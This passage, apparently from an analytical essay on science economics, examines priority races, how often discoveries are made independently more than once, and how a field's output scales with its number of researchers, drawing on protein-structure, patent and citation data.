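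Like Merton, Dasgupta and Maskin think that some parallel research is worth having. Parallel projects will sometimes both succeed, so the existence of multiples alone does not show that researchers duplicate each other too much. Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively concluded, however, that there are more multiples than there should be. If they are right, standard approaches have more people working on them than they need, and their results are easier to replace than they would be if a planner assigned the work.

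### Hard problems and popular ones

*Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) models researchers who choose among projects of varying importance and difficulty and split the credit equally with anyone else who succeeds at the same project.

Suppose two researchers each choose between a routine problem worth 1, which either would solve with probability 80%, and a hard problem worth 8, which either would solve with probability 5%. If both take the routine problem, each expects 0.48 in credit. Moving to the hard problem would bring only 0.40, so both stay. Yet the second researcher adds just 0.16 to the expected value of solving the routine problem, because the first will probably solve it anyway. Working on the hard problem instead would add 0.40.

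One remedy is to give the hard problem more credit than it deserves. If solving it brought 10 instead of 8, one of the researchers would switch to it. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), Kleinberg and Oren's main finding is that a research community may have to over-reward its key challenges to get them solved. A field that seems to overvalue difficult work may therefore be correcting for the appeal of easier problems.

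Another remedy is to divide the credit unfairly. Famous scientists tend to get more than their share, which Merton called the "Matthew effect". Suppose that when both researchers solve the routine problem, the famous one gets all the credit. The other then expects only 0.16 from it and moves to the hard problem. This helps because the lesser-known researcher's reward now matches what they add. But it works only if credit is divided in the right way, and nobody sets it deliberately. Bergstrom and colleagues also point out that in many cases no adjustment of the available kinds of credit would produce the best arrangement.

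Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, modeled an economy with a fixed number of researchers. Since the total is fixed, there can't be too many researchers overall, but there can be too many on some problems and too few on others. Researchers move until every problem that anyone works on offers the same expected reward per person. A planner would move them until adding one more person to any of these problems brought the same benefit.

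Suppose 20 trained researchers can work on the problem worth 100 or on any of ten smaller problems worth 9 each, with h and r still at 0.05. If all 20 choose the large problem, each expects a reward of 4.76. Someone who moved to a small problem would work on it alone but expect only 4.50, so nobody moves. The total value is 95, but it would be 136 with ten people on the large problem and one on each small one. The first researcher to move would give up 0.26 in expected reward and add about 4.3 to the total.

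In this way, a field can crowd onto one problem and leave ten others empty even though everyone is behaving sensibly. Someone else would probably find the results on the large problem anyway, but nobody else is likely to find those on the small ones. By accepting slightly less credit, a researcher can therefore do work that is much harder to replace.

Hopenhayn and Squintani estimated the loss for a smooth distribution of problem values, with a few very valuable problems and many less valuable ones. In the version where researchers never change problems, the best allocation was worth at most about 20% more than the competitive one. They argue that the loss can be far larger when researchers move on to new problems, for two reasons. First, when one person solves a popular problem, everyone else working on it must pay to switch. Second, competitors hurry because someone else may solve a good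 problem first, but there is less need to hurry than they think, since a problem that nobody solves this year will still be available next year.

If the number of researchers is fixed, anyone who replaces a researcher leaving a popular problem must come from another problem, and that vacancy may be filled from a third. The chain ends with the loss of a researcher from a problem that was barely attractive enough for anyone to work on. The date of the famous result hardly changes, but some less famous result comes later or not at all.

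### When crowding is wasteful

Loury's race looks wasteful and Kitcher's looks useful, although both reward only the winner, mainly because they assume different alternatives. In Loury's race, an entrant who stayed out would save 5 that could pay for something else. In Kitcher's example, the number of chemists is fixed, and if they weren't competing for a prize, they would all use X-rays. Whether an extra researcher on a popular problem is a waste depends on what that person would otherwise do.

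Crowding can even be the best arrangement. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe a special case in which researchers do not get in each other's way and can switch problems without any loss. Everyone should then work on the most valuable open problem until somebody solves it and then move to the next, and competing researchers would do this anyway. The case is unrealistic because real researchers have skills and equipment that suit some problems better than others, but it is closer to the truth where switching is easy.

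Whether 19 entrants are too many also depends on how much more a result is worth to society than to its finder. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that the social return on innovation is about twice the private return. If the result in the race were worth 200 to society while its prize stayed at 100, the best number of entrants would rise from three or four to five, still far below 19. Nineteen would be best only if the result were worth about 20 times its prize. An average invention is unlikely to be worth that much, but a vaccine in an epidemic might be.

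Bergstrom and colleagues therefore reject any general rule that races attract too many people. The number who enter depends on the credit scientists expect, while the best number depends on what society gains, so either can be larger. The researchers also show that generous sharing can discourage entry. In one example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, can work on a two-stage problem. If they publish the first stage as soon as one of them solves it, Elton drops out, because Daniela is stronger and the second stage alone is not worth his effort. If only a complete solution earned credit, both would stay to the end. With the numbers chosen for the example, the complete solution takes about 5% longer on average when they publish as they go.

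All these models assign little or no value to a second discovery, which is reasonable if the first is correct. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the priority rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. When findings are unreliable, the confirmation that Merton saw in a second discovery matters more, yet the priority rule gives the second team almost no reward. If nineteen teams race for a result and one publishes it, the other eighteen have little reason to check whether it is true.

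## How often is the same result found twice, and is it more common in crowded areas?

If researchers crowd onto problems that look valuable, as models of priority races predict, different teams should often reach the same result. Measuring how often this happens requires counting the repeats among all the results in a field, because lists of multiple discoveries leave out results found only once. Estimates of this kind range from about one in 5,000 to about one in 20.

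### Five counts

The oldest estimate comes from a 1966 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had "anticipated" their work, or scooped them. According to *How common is independent discovery?* by the economist Matt Clancy, 63% said this had happened at least once in their careers, and 16% said more than once. When Hagstrom asked about their current project, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to it.

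If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being scooped over a whole project was about 2.5%. That may be too low, because a scientist would need about 40 projects at that rate to have a 63% chance of being scooped at least once, and many respondents had probably finished fewer. Scientists who give up a project after a rival publishes also stop thinking of it as current, so the estimate may leave out those scoops.

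Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used records rather than memory. Their source was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Nearly all journals require biologists to deposit a structure there before publication. The archive keeps the deposit confidential until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, and releases it after a year if no paper has appeared. The records therefore show when two teams finished the same structure without seeing each other's results. They also include finished projects that never became papers, which a search of journals would miss.

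Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team had already deposited its structure by the time the first team's became public. They treated two proteins as the same if their amino acid sequences were at least 50% similar. Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, 3,279 (about 5%) were in a race. A project's chance of being in a race and losing it was about 3%. Since the winner of a race also had a rival, 5% is the better measure of how often two teams were working on the same protein.

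Two teams raced to determine the structure of the enzyme cytochrome P450cam bound to a partner protein. A team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. By the spring of 2013 the Irvine team had caught up, and it deposited its structure one week before the Leiden team did. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team wrote that the two structures showed the proteins in essentially identical arrangements. If the Irvine team had never worked on the problem, biologists would have had the structure about two months later.

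The losers' structures were also about as accurate as the winners' across all the races, so in these cases the replacement would have been as good as the original. The same can't be said of Wallace's essay as a replacement for *On the Origin of Species*.

Painter and colleagues (2020) studied evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary theory to health and disease. They looked for new technical words, which they assumed usually mark ideas borrowed from another field. According to Clancy, 3,488 such words entered the field's papers between 2007 and 2011 and appeared again in a later year. For 197 of them (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. This is an upper limit on how often separate researchers found the same result, because the same author may have written both papers, and two papers can use the same borrowed idea to reach different results.

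Michaël Bikard (2020) searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together in the same brackets, which suggests that readers think the two papers make the same point. Clancy reports that Bikard found 10,927 such pairs, many of them published back to back in the same issue of a journal. PubMed held 29.3 million papers, so there was about one pair for every 2,700 papers.

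The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

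### Why the counts differ so much

The five counts cover different lengths of time and miss different kinds of duplicates, so biologists do not necessarily duplicate each other a hundred times as often as inventors do.

| Source of the count | Rate | Time within which the second discovery must come | Duplicates that the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom's survey | About 2.5% of projects | The length of a project | Projects that scientists gave up after a scoop |
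| Protein Data Bank | 5% of projects in a race, 3% scooped | A few months | Rivals who had not yet finished |
| New words in evolutionary medicine | At most 5.6% of words | The same calendar year | The same idea under different names |
| Paired citations in PubMed | One pair per 2,700 papers | No fixed limit | Papers that few people cite |
| Patent interferences | 0.02% of applications | No fixed limit, but both applications must be in dispute | Inventors who never applied, and overlaps that never led to a decision |

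An interference decision happens only if two inventors both apply for a patent, an official notices the overlap, and the dispute lasts until somebody rules on it. Most duplicated inventions probably don't meet all three conditions. Bikard's method is similarly strict. Each paper needs at least five citations, and the full text of at least three papers that cite both must be available. Nobody seems to know how many PubMed papers could qualify. If only one in 80 could, there would be three pairs for every 100 eligible papers, close to the rate in structural biology.

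The Protein Data Bank comes closest to a complete record, but even there the main count includes only rivals who had finished. Hill and Stein found another 1,778 projects in which a team had collected its X-ray data but had not deposited a structure when a rival's became public, compared with 1,668 losing projects in the main count. Neither count includes teams that gave up before depositing anything.

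These late teams took about 1.4 years longer to finish than teams whose rivals scooped them after they had deposited. Their papers were more likely to report several structures, and the titles were less likely to contain the word "structure" and more likely to contain "function", "mechanism" or "analysis". They also made more use of a technique that builds a new model from a similar, already solved structure. So a team that would have made the same discovery often turned its project into a follow-up, and a reader of the two papers might not realize that they began as the same project.

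The 5% figure is also too low because many of the 67,297 projects involve proteins whose basic structure somebody had already published, so they could not have been first. A companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), kept only the first structure of each protein. Among those from ordinary university and company laboratories, about 8% had a rival who had already finished. This is the most useful of all these figures for judging replaceability, because it measures the share of new results that someone else was about to publish.

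### From a scoop rate to a 20-year estimate

Scooping happens over months, but someone who wants to know whether a result was replaceable may care about decades. Clancy offers a rough conversion between the two, which assumes that a project takes one year, that there is a 2–3% chance of a rival publishing the same result in that time, and that if the researcher drops the project, the chance of someone else publishing the result stays at 2–3% every year.

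The chance that nobody publishes it in any one year is then 97–98%. Over 20 years, that chance falls to 54% (0.97^20) at the higher rate and 67% (0.98^20) at the lower one. The result replaceability over 20 years is therefore 33–46%. On these assumptions, it is more likely than not that nobody would have found a typical paper's result within 20 years.

If the same 2–3% is spread over a two-year project, the chance that nobody finds the result in 20 years rises to 74–82%. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, the chance that nobody finds it falls to 12%. Clancy suggests 10% as a possible figure for an important paper, but as an illustration, not a measurement.

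The conversion depends heavily on how long a period the original percentage covers. Clancy considers one year short for a research project, and so thinks 54–67% is, if anything, too low. That is reasonable for Hagstrom's survey, which asked about whole projects. In structural biology, however, the 3% covers only the wait between depositing a structure and publishing it. If that wait is four months, 3% corresponds to about 9% a year, and the chance that nobody finds the result in 20 years is 16%, not 54%. Depending on the period assumed, one could therefore conclude from the same measurement that most results are hard to replace or that most are easy to replace.

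The yearly chance is also unlikely to stay constant. A problem may become easier as instruments improve and people solve the problems around it, or it may go out of fashion. If the chance starts at 2.5% and stays there, the chance that nobody finds the result in 20 years is 60%. If the yearly chance grows by a tenth each year, that falls to 22%, and if it shrinks by a tenth each year, that rises to 80%. We have no good measurements of which pattern is more common.

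The calculation also assumes that nobody new would have started on the problem if it had stayed open. Some people would have, but chose not to because the result had been published. Counting them could greatly raise the estimated chance of a second discovery for an attractive problem, though it would make little difference for one that never interested many people.

Patent records provide a partial check because they show when somebody claims an existing invention again years later. Examiners reject an application if an earlier patent already describes the invention. Clancy reports that Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) followed 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007 and found that examiners used about 14% of them to reject an application filed between 2008 and 2017.

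Many of those applications overlapped only partly with the earlier patent, and the applicant could narrow the claims and try again. To allow for this, Clancy used a separate sample from Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in which examiners rejected 56% of applications for lack of novelty at some stage and 32% never became patents. Even if every failed application failed for lack of novelty, at most 57% (32/56) of those rejections were final. 57% of 14% is 8%, so later applicants reinvented roughly 8% of patented inventions over a decade, or 0.8% a year. At that rate, 85% of inventions would still have no second inventor after 20 years.

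Clancy puts little weight on the 8% figure. Some of the rejected applicants had probably seen the earlier patent and were trying to get around it, so the figure is too high as a measure of independent invention. It also leaves out the many inventors who would have searched the records, found the patent and stopped, which makes it too low. The second problem is more serious here, because those inventors might have found the result themselves if the patent had not existed.

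Uneven rates also matter here, because using the average rate overstates how many results will be found again. Suppose one result in five has a 10% yearly chance of a second discoverer, and the other four have a 0.5% chance. The average is 2.4%, but 75% of the results would still have no second discoverer after 20 years, compared with 62% if they all had the average chance. The figure would be only 12% for the first group and 90% for the second, so it matters a good deal whether we can tell in advance which group a result belongs to.

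### Do important problems have more rivals?

Hill and Stein tested this with the protein records. They needed to know how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They could not use citations to the finished paper, because researchers may cite a paper for its quality or its authors' fame.

Hill and Stein therefore forecast citations from facts that a biologist could have known beforehand: the type of protein, the species it came from, the gene that codes for it and how many papers already discussed it. This gave them more than 4,000 possible predictors, which they narrowed down with LASSO, a statistical method that discards predictors that add little. They then forecast where each structure would rank by citations in its first three years, and called this forecast rank its "potential". Human proteins and much-studied proteins tended to rank higher.

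Structures with more potential were more likely to be in a race. Fewer than 6% of those with the lowest potential were in one, compared with more than 10% of those with the highest. A structure nine-tenths of the way up the range was over 60% more likely to be in a race than one a tenth of the way up. Teams also put more people on promising proteins. Papers on the most promising ones had about 7.5 authors on average, compared with 6.5 for the least promising.

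These figures give the share of structures that had a finished rival, not the number of teams at work. Clancy, describing an earlier version of the research, reports that the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions to the archive as the median group. That suggests a much steeper rise in interest, but submissions can be years apart, so they don't show how many teams were racing at the same time.

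Even among the most promising proteins, nearly nine in ten had no rival who had finished by the time the first structure appeared. This figure leaves out rivals who were still working, such as one who was a year from finishing. The true effect of importance is probably larger than in the published comparison, because the forecasts explain only about 18% of the variation in how structures ranked. The "high potential" group therefore includes many proteins that few people cared about, and the "low potential" group includes some that many people wanted.

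Three cruder comparisons show the same pattern. In the protein records, papers on contested structures averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on uncontested ones. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to report being scooped, even after he allowed for how many papers they had published. In Cotropia and Schwartz's data, patents that examiners later used to reject other applications tended to be more valuable. Other patents cited them more, and their owners were more likely to pay to renew them and to go to court over them.

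All three are weaker tests than the forecasts, because they measure importance in hindsight. A patent that many people know about may attract imitators as well as independent inventors. A scientist in a busy field will collect both citations and rivals, whatever the importance of any particular result. But the three tests come from different fields and kinds of record, so it would be surprising if they were all biased in the same direction.

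### What crowding does to the work

In the same study, Hill and Stein examined whether competition changes how carefully people work. They began with a model of two scientists who may each start the same project. The longer a scientist works on it, the better the result, but the greater the risk that the other publishes first. An important project is more likely to have a second scientist on it, so each has more reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their most important projects fastest and least well.

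The records fit the prediction. Teams took about 1.6 years to get from X-ray data to a finished structure for the most promising proteins and almost 1.9 years for the least promising. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality into an index: the resolution of the X-ray data, how well the model fitted data the team had set aside for checking, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. High-potential structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations below low-potential ones on this index. The difference is large enough to matter in practice. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of a resolution specialists recommend for designing drugs.

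To check whether important proteins are simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein allowed for protein size, a strong predictor of quality. This reduced the effect by only about a tenth. The effect also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so it does not arise just because careless scientists choose important proteins.

Their best evidence comes from "structural genomics" groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had much less reason to worry about being first. If haste causes poor quality, the quality of their work should fall less between low- and high-potential proteins than it does in other laboratories. The drop was indeed smaller, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The groups also spent slightly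 longer on high-potential proteins, whereas other laboratories spent less time on them.

Hill and Stein found similar results in a survey experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those who read that another team was probably working on it said they would take 11 months to finish, compared with 17 months for those who read that they were probably alone. They also planned slightly fewer checks. The differences were mostly in the same direction among researchers in nine other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology.

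This complicates the estimate of a speed-up, because the constant-rate model assumes that the remaining searchers keep the same pace when one of them leaves. If they know that a rival has left, they may slow down and do better work. The result would then come later than the model predicts but be more reliable. The effect may be weaker in a secretive field, since people respond to the rivals they think they have.

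Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. The first improvement took about three years on average and usually required new crystals and a new experiment, so it cost nearly as much as starting from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that biologists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on such repeats since the archive opened in 1971. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which repeats were meant to improve quality and how much each one cost.

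In the early days of structural biology, scientists avoided some of this duplication by announcing when they had grown crystals of a protein, and others would often leave them to solve the structure. Growing crystals depends heavily on luck, so several attempts can be useful, but a second team adds less once somebody has succeeded. The custom broke down as the field grew and the number of unsolved structures shrank. A small field can have little duplication because its members know each other and divide up the problems, and it may lose that advantage as it grows.

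### Fear of rivals

Structural biologists expect to be scooped far more often than they are. Hill and Stein asked them to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and to estimate the chance that someone would scoop them before publication. The average estimate was 27%, but only about 3% of all projects were actually scooped.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the question described an unusually good project. In comparable cases, where one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the scoop came soon after the losing team's deposit, Hill and Stein found that the figure was 8%. Respondents therefore overestimated by a factor of about three rather than nine. Some may also have been thinking of rival papers that overlapped with theirs in ways the archive does not record. Only 822 of the 8,984 biologists whom Hill and Stein contacted took part,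 and people who had been scooped may have been overrepresented among them.

Respondents also overestimated the harm of being scooped. They expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner's, but the real difference was about 21%. The scooped paper got about 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas most economic models of races assume that the winner takes everything. About 85% of scooped projects became papers.

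Researchers' anxiety about priority, which Merton used as evidence, is a poor guide to how many rivals they have, at least in structural biology. A researcher who says that "three other groups were about to publish this" may well be sincere but wrong.

### Importance that people can see beforehand

A result is most likely to be found twice when many people can tell in advance that it will matter. Structural biology is especially prone to this kind of crowding because biologists have a list of known proteins, largely agree on which are important, and use similar methods to solve their structures. In Hill and Stein's survey experiment, the promise of a high-impact paper raised the expected chance of a competitor in every field, but by much more in structural biology than elsewhere. Importance should attract fewer rivals in fields where people disagree about which problems matter, or where the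 main achievement is to notice a new one.

Clancy reaches a similar conclusion and compares knowledge to a tree. The trunk would have grown in much the same way regardless, because many people can see where it is going, but the branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere. The greatest loss would come from removing a discovery whose importance became clear only later, because few people would have been searching for it and for years nobody would have known it was missing.

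## What happens to a field's output when researchers join or leave?

Duplicate discoveries are one sign that researchers overlap. Another is that a field's total output grows more slowly than its number of researchers. Economists who study growth usually write this as

output = c × L^λ,

where L is the number of researchers, c is a constant and λ (lambda) is the *crowding exponent*. Output here means the flow of new results at a given state of knowledge. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is 0.5, doubling the field raises its output by only 41%, and it takes four times as many researchers to double the output.

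An extra researcher adds λ times the field's average output per person. With λ = 0.5 and c = 1, a field of 100 people produces 10 units, or 0.1 each. The 101st person raises the total to about 10.05, so they add 0.05, half the average.

| Crowding exponent (λ) | Rise in output when a field doubles | Output of a field ten times as large | Fall in output when a tenth of researchers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
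| 0.2 | 15% | 1.6 times | 2% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 3.2 times | 5% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 5.6 times | 8% |
| 1 | 100% | 10 times | 10% |

Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, call the effect of an exponent below 1 "stepping on toes". Individual researchers don't notice it, because each is a tiny part of the total and sees their output rise in proportion to their effort. The loss falls on other researchers, as it does when one more person enters a priority race.

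A low exponent doesn't mean that there are too many researchers. An added researcher who contributes half the average can still be well worth paying for if the average is very large. Jones and Williams studied research by profit-making firms, not basic science, and allowed for researchers duplicating each other's work. They still concluded that the best level of research spending was at least four times the actual level, because they put the return to society at 30% or more a year, compared with 7% for ordinary capital.

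### Why the exponent does not measure replaceability

At least three things can push the exponent below 1, and they have different consequences when a researcher leaves. An exponent of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of what a researcher finds would have been found anyway.

Total output can be identical whether the cause is duplication, weaker recruits or the time it takes to keep up with the field. If it is duplication, a newcomer may find as many results as anyone else, but other people find many of the same ones. If it is weaker recruits, the newcomer finds fewer results, and perhaps nobody else would have found any of them. If it is the time it takes to keep up, the newcomer may find plenty of original results, but everyone else has more to read and so discovers a little less.

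Price's orchard isolates the effect of duplication. Its thousand pickers get 632 apples, or 0.632 each, but only 368 pickers have an apple to themselves, so removing a random picker reduces the total by 0.368 of an apple on average. Dividing 0.368 by 0.632 gives an exponent of 0.58 at that level of crowding.

The exponent in the orchard is therefore the share of picked apples that have only one picker. If duplicated results alone explained an exponent of 0.5, half of all discoveries would be made more than once. Hill and Stein found that for about 8% of newly solved proteins, a rival had already finished, which would give an exponent of 0.92. The true exponent for structural biology is probably lower, because teams that give up when a rival publishes have also duplicated work but leave no second result to count. Even so, 8% is so far below half that duplication seems unlikely to explain a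 very low exponent unless a great many projects are abandoned.

One minus the exponent doesn't equal replaceability, even in the orchard, where duplication is the only cause of diminishing returns. There, one minus the exponent is 42%, but a picker's chance of sharing an apple is 63%.

The exponent also falls as a field grows. It is 0.95 with one picker for every ten apples and 0.16 with three pickers for every apple. A young field with many untouched problems may therefore get nearly full value from each recruit, even if a mature field gets little. Using a single exponent for both is convenient but risky if the field is about to grow tenfold.

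### Weaker recruits

If the people best suited to research enter it first, later recruits will be less productive on average. Suppose a field triples in size and the average ability of its members halves. Its output rises by 50%, so someone who counted only the number of researchers would infer that output grows as field size to the power of 0.37, even if no two researchers worked on the same thing.

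Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that something like this has happened in the United States, where the share of workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. They had no direct measure of research ability over that period, so they inferred it from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had been earning less than the researchers who stayed, while people who moved into research had been earning more than the graduates who stayed in other jobs. If the people who switch are those closest to the borderline between research and other work, then the borderline researcher is less able than the average one.

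They combined this with the growing spread of earnings since 1960 and estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. Most of the fall comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who become researchers has declined, which by itself would have raised the average slightly.

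Earnings are an indirect measure of ability, and the result depends heavily on how their growing spread is interpreted in the model, but two other kinds of record support it. Scientists and engineers in a survey that began in 1997 had lower aptitude test scores than those in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers' scores did not fall in the same way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors. Ekerdt and Wu warn that this could reflect less experience rather than less ability, particularly if newcomers now have more to learn before they can contribute.

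If weaker recruits are a large part of the explanation, the loss from removing a researcher depends mainly on which researcher it is. A field loses little when a borderline recruit leaves, because they would have found little, but it could lose several times the average when someone far above the borderline leaves. Other researchers won't necessarily make up either loss. The exponent describes the borderline recruit, so it is a poor guide to the value of an established researcher.

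### Time spent keeping up

A field can also slow down because its members have to absorb each other's work. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, model this simply by treating knowledge as a ladder, with each researcher on some rung. At random moments, once per unit of time on average, a researcher either takes a new step up or catches up by copying someone higher.

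In the first version everybody knows who is ahead. Those on the top rung try to extend the ladder, and always succeed when their turn comes, while everyone else jumps straight to the top. Just after a discovery, only one person is there. In a community of N people, the chance that the next person to act is the one at the top is 1/N. If it is someone else, that person joins the top, and the chance becomes 2/N, then 3/N, and so on. This is the arithmetic of the birthday problem, in which a room of only 23 people is more likely than not to contain a shared birthday. The number of actions between discoveries grows with the square root of N, and so does the speed of progress, which is approximately

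√(2N/π).

A community of 100 researchers makes about eight discoveries per unit of time. Quadrupling it to 400 researchers only doubles the output to 16, so the crowding exponent is 0.5. The 100 researchers take 100 actions in that time, and about 92% of those go into catching up. With 10,000 researchers, the share is above 99%.

In this version, nobody makes a discovery that has already been made, because anyone who is behind copies the result instead. Each discovery is still very easy to replace. In the community of 100, about 12 people are on the top rung when one of them takes the next step. If that step had not happened, one of the other 11 would have taken it after a delay shorter than the usual interval between discoveries. A field could therefore have no repeat discoveries, an exponent of 0.5 and almost completely replaceable results.

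That last feature arises because the ladder allows only one next step. Nunn and colleagues think that real knowledge branches like a tree. If the 12 people at the front each took a different branch, keeping up might take much the same effort, but far fewer people could make each discovery.

The square-root result also depends on everybody knowing whom to copy. In the second version of the model, researchers don't know who is ahead. Each spends a fixed share of their time on new steps and otherwise copies a randomly chosen colleague, if that colleague knows more. The rate of progress then has a ceiling, however many people join. The paper's formulas imply that two researchers who divide their time in the best way advance about 6% faster than one person alone, and that an unlimited number advance only 44% faster. The best share of time to spend on new steps falls from about 95% for two people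 to 72% for a very large community.

The assumption that researchers must learn from each other can imply that a field's output grows as the square root of its size or barely grows, depending on how easily researchers can find the best existing work. The model is useful as a possible mechanism, but it contains no data from real fields, and its agreement with an exponent of 0.5 is not evidence that 0.5 is correct.

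### How uncertain the estimates are

The usual way to estimate the exponent starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, present it, technology A grows at the rate

θ × A^(−β) × L^λ,

where θ is a constant. The extra parameter, β, describes how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. For a whole economy, A is usually total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain.

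Published values of λ vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and cites Jones and Williams for some evidence that the value is above 0.5. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020), which found strong stepping on toes, with an average λ of only about 0.2. It also found some sign of publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research by the number of workers. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 68% if λ is 0.75 and by 15% if it is 0.2.

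One reason for the disagreement is that even a century of steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. In the example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%. Those rates are equally consistent with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.6, or a λ of 0.25 and a β of 0.8. In the first case, researchers barely crowd each other but the remaining ideas are very hard to find, whereas in the last, ideas are easier to find but researchers crowd each other badly.

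Weaker recruits make this even harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reads Ekerdt and Wu as showing that about half of the apparent stepping on toes is a fall in average ability. But in their 2024 draft, Ekerdt and Wu set the exponent to 1 and used the fall in ability to correct the parameter for how much harder ideas become to find. The same evidence can therefore change the estimate of either parameter, depending on which one the economist leaves free.

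The other difficulty is measuring research input. Erdil and colleagues give the example of computer chess, where the relevant researchers might be the few people who write the best chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the first group can grow much faster than the second. Faster computers also help, but a count of people leaves them out. Economists who studied falling research productivity had to abandon an otherwise excellent series on the price of light because generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and they couldn't work out which research to count.

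Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming λ = 0. This is much more likely to be because the data are too noisy than because the number of researchers makes no difference, which is what an exponent of zero would mean.

These estimates also describe whole economies or broad technologies. A field of a few hundred people could have a much higher or lower exponent, so I would not use the published values to predict what one more person would add.

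### Large fields and their most-cited papers

Another approach is to compare fields of different sizes. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 across the 241 subjects in the Web of Science database, along with the 1.8 billion citations among them. They measured a field's size by the number of papers it published in a year, not the number of researchers.

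Their theory is that too many new papers prevent good ideas from getting attention. Overloaded readers and reviewers understand a paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors present their work that way and unfamiliar ideas get neglected. New ideas also compete for attention. If they arrive too quickly, none has time to spread from a small group of readers to the whole field before the next one distracts those readers.

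The citation patterns fit this account. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers is more stable in larger fields. Its correlation from one year to the next is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000, while the bottom half's share fell from 44% to about 20%. New papers that become famous typically take nine years to do so in a field of 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in the largest fields, which suggests that in those fields they don't become famous by gaining readers gradually.

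Chu and Evans also used the disruption score, which Li and colleagues used to look for multiples. A paper's score is positive when later papers tend to cite it without citing its references. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, about 49% of papers have a positive score, compared with about 27% at 10,000 papers a year and 13% at 100,000. The share of papers that score in the top 5% overall falls from 8.8% to 3.6% and then to 0.6% across the same field sizes.

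"Slowed progress" here means that the most-cited papers change more slowly and that a smaller share of new papers displaces older work. The number of such papers still rises as the field grows. Multiplying the shares by the size of the field gives about 88 highly disruptive papers a year in the smallest case, 360 in the middle one and 600 in the largest. A hundredfold increase in papers goes with about a sevenfold increase in highly disruptive ones (an exponent of roughly 0.4). Most of the slowdown comes between the middle and largest cases, where ten times as many papers yield only two-thirds more highly disruptive ones.

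That exponent is for papers, and a field can publish more papers without having more researchers. Nunn and colleagues cite the study as finding slower progress per researcher in fields with more researchers, but Chu and Evans did not count researchers or measure progress directly. If each researcher splits the same work into more papers, the share of disruptive papers will fall even though the rate of discovery has not changed.

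The disruption score may also fall for mechanical reasons. If a paper has a long list of references, some of them already famous, almost any later paper that cites it is likely to cite at least one of those references too. This lowers the first paper's score whatever its contribution. Since citations in large fields concentrate on famous papers, part of the fall in disruption may reflect that concentration rather than a separate effect.

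Age could also explain this, because fields usually grow as they get older, and an old field may have settled on the right foundations. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, therefore compared years within each field and controlled for calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the year-to-year correlation among the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply an increase of about 0.25, so most of the raw difference between small and large fields seems to come from factors other than size. Individual authors' citations shifted too. In electrical engineering, when the field grew tenfold, the same author's citations became about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 0.1% of papers.

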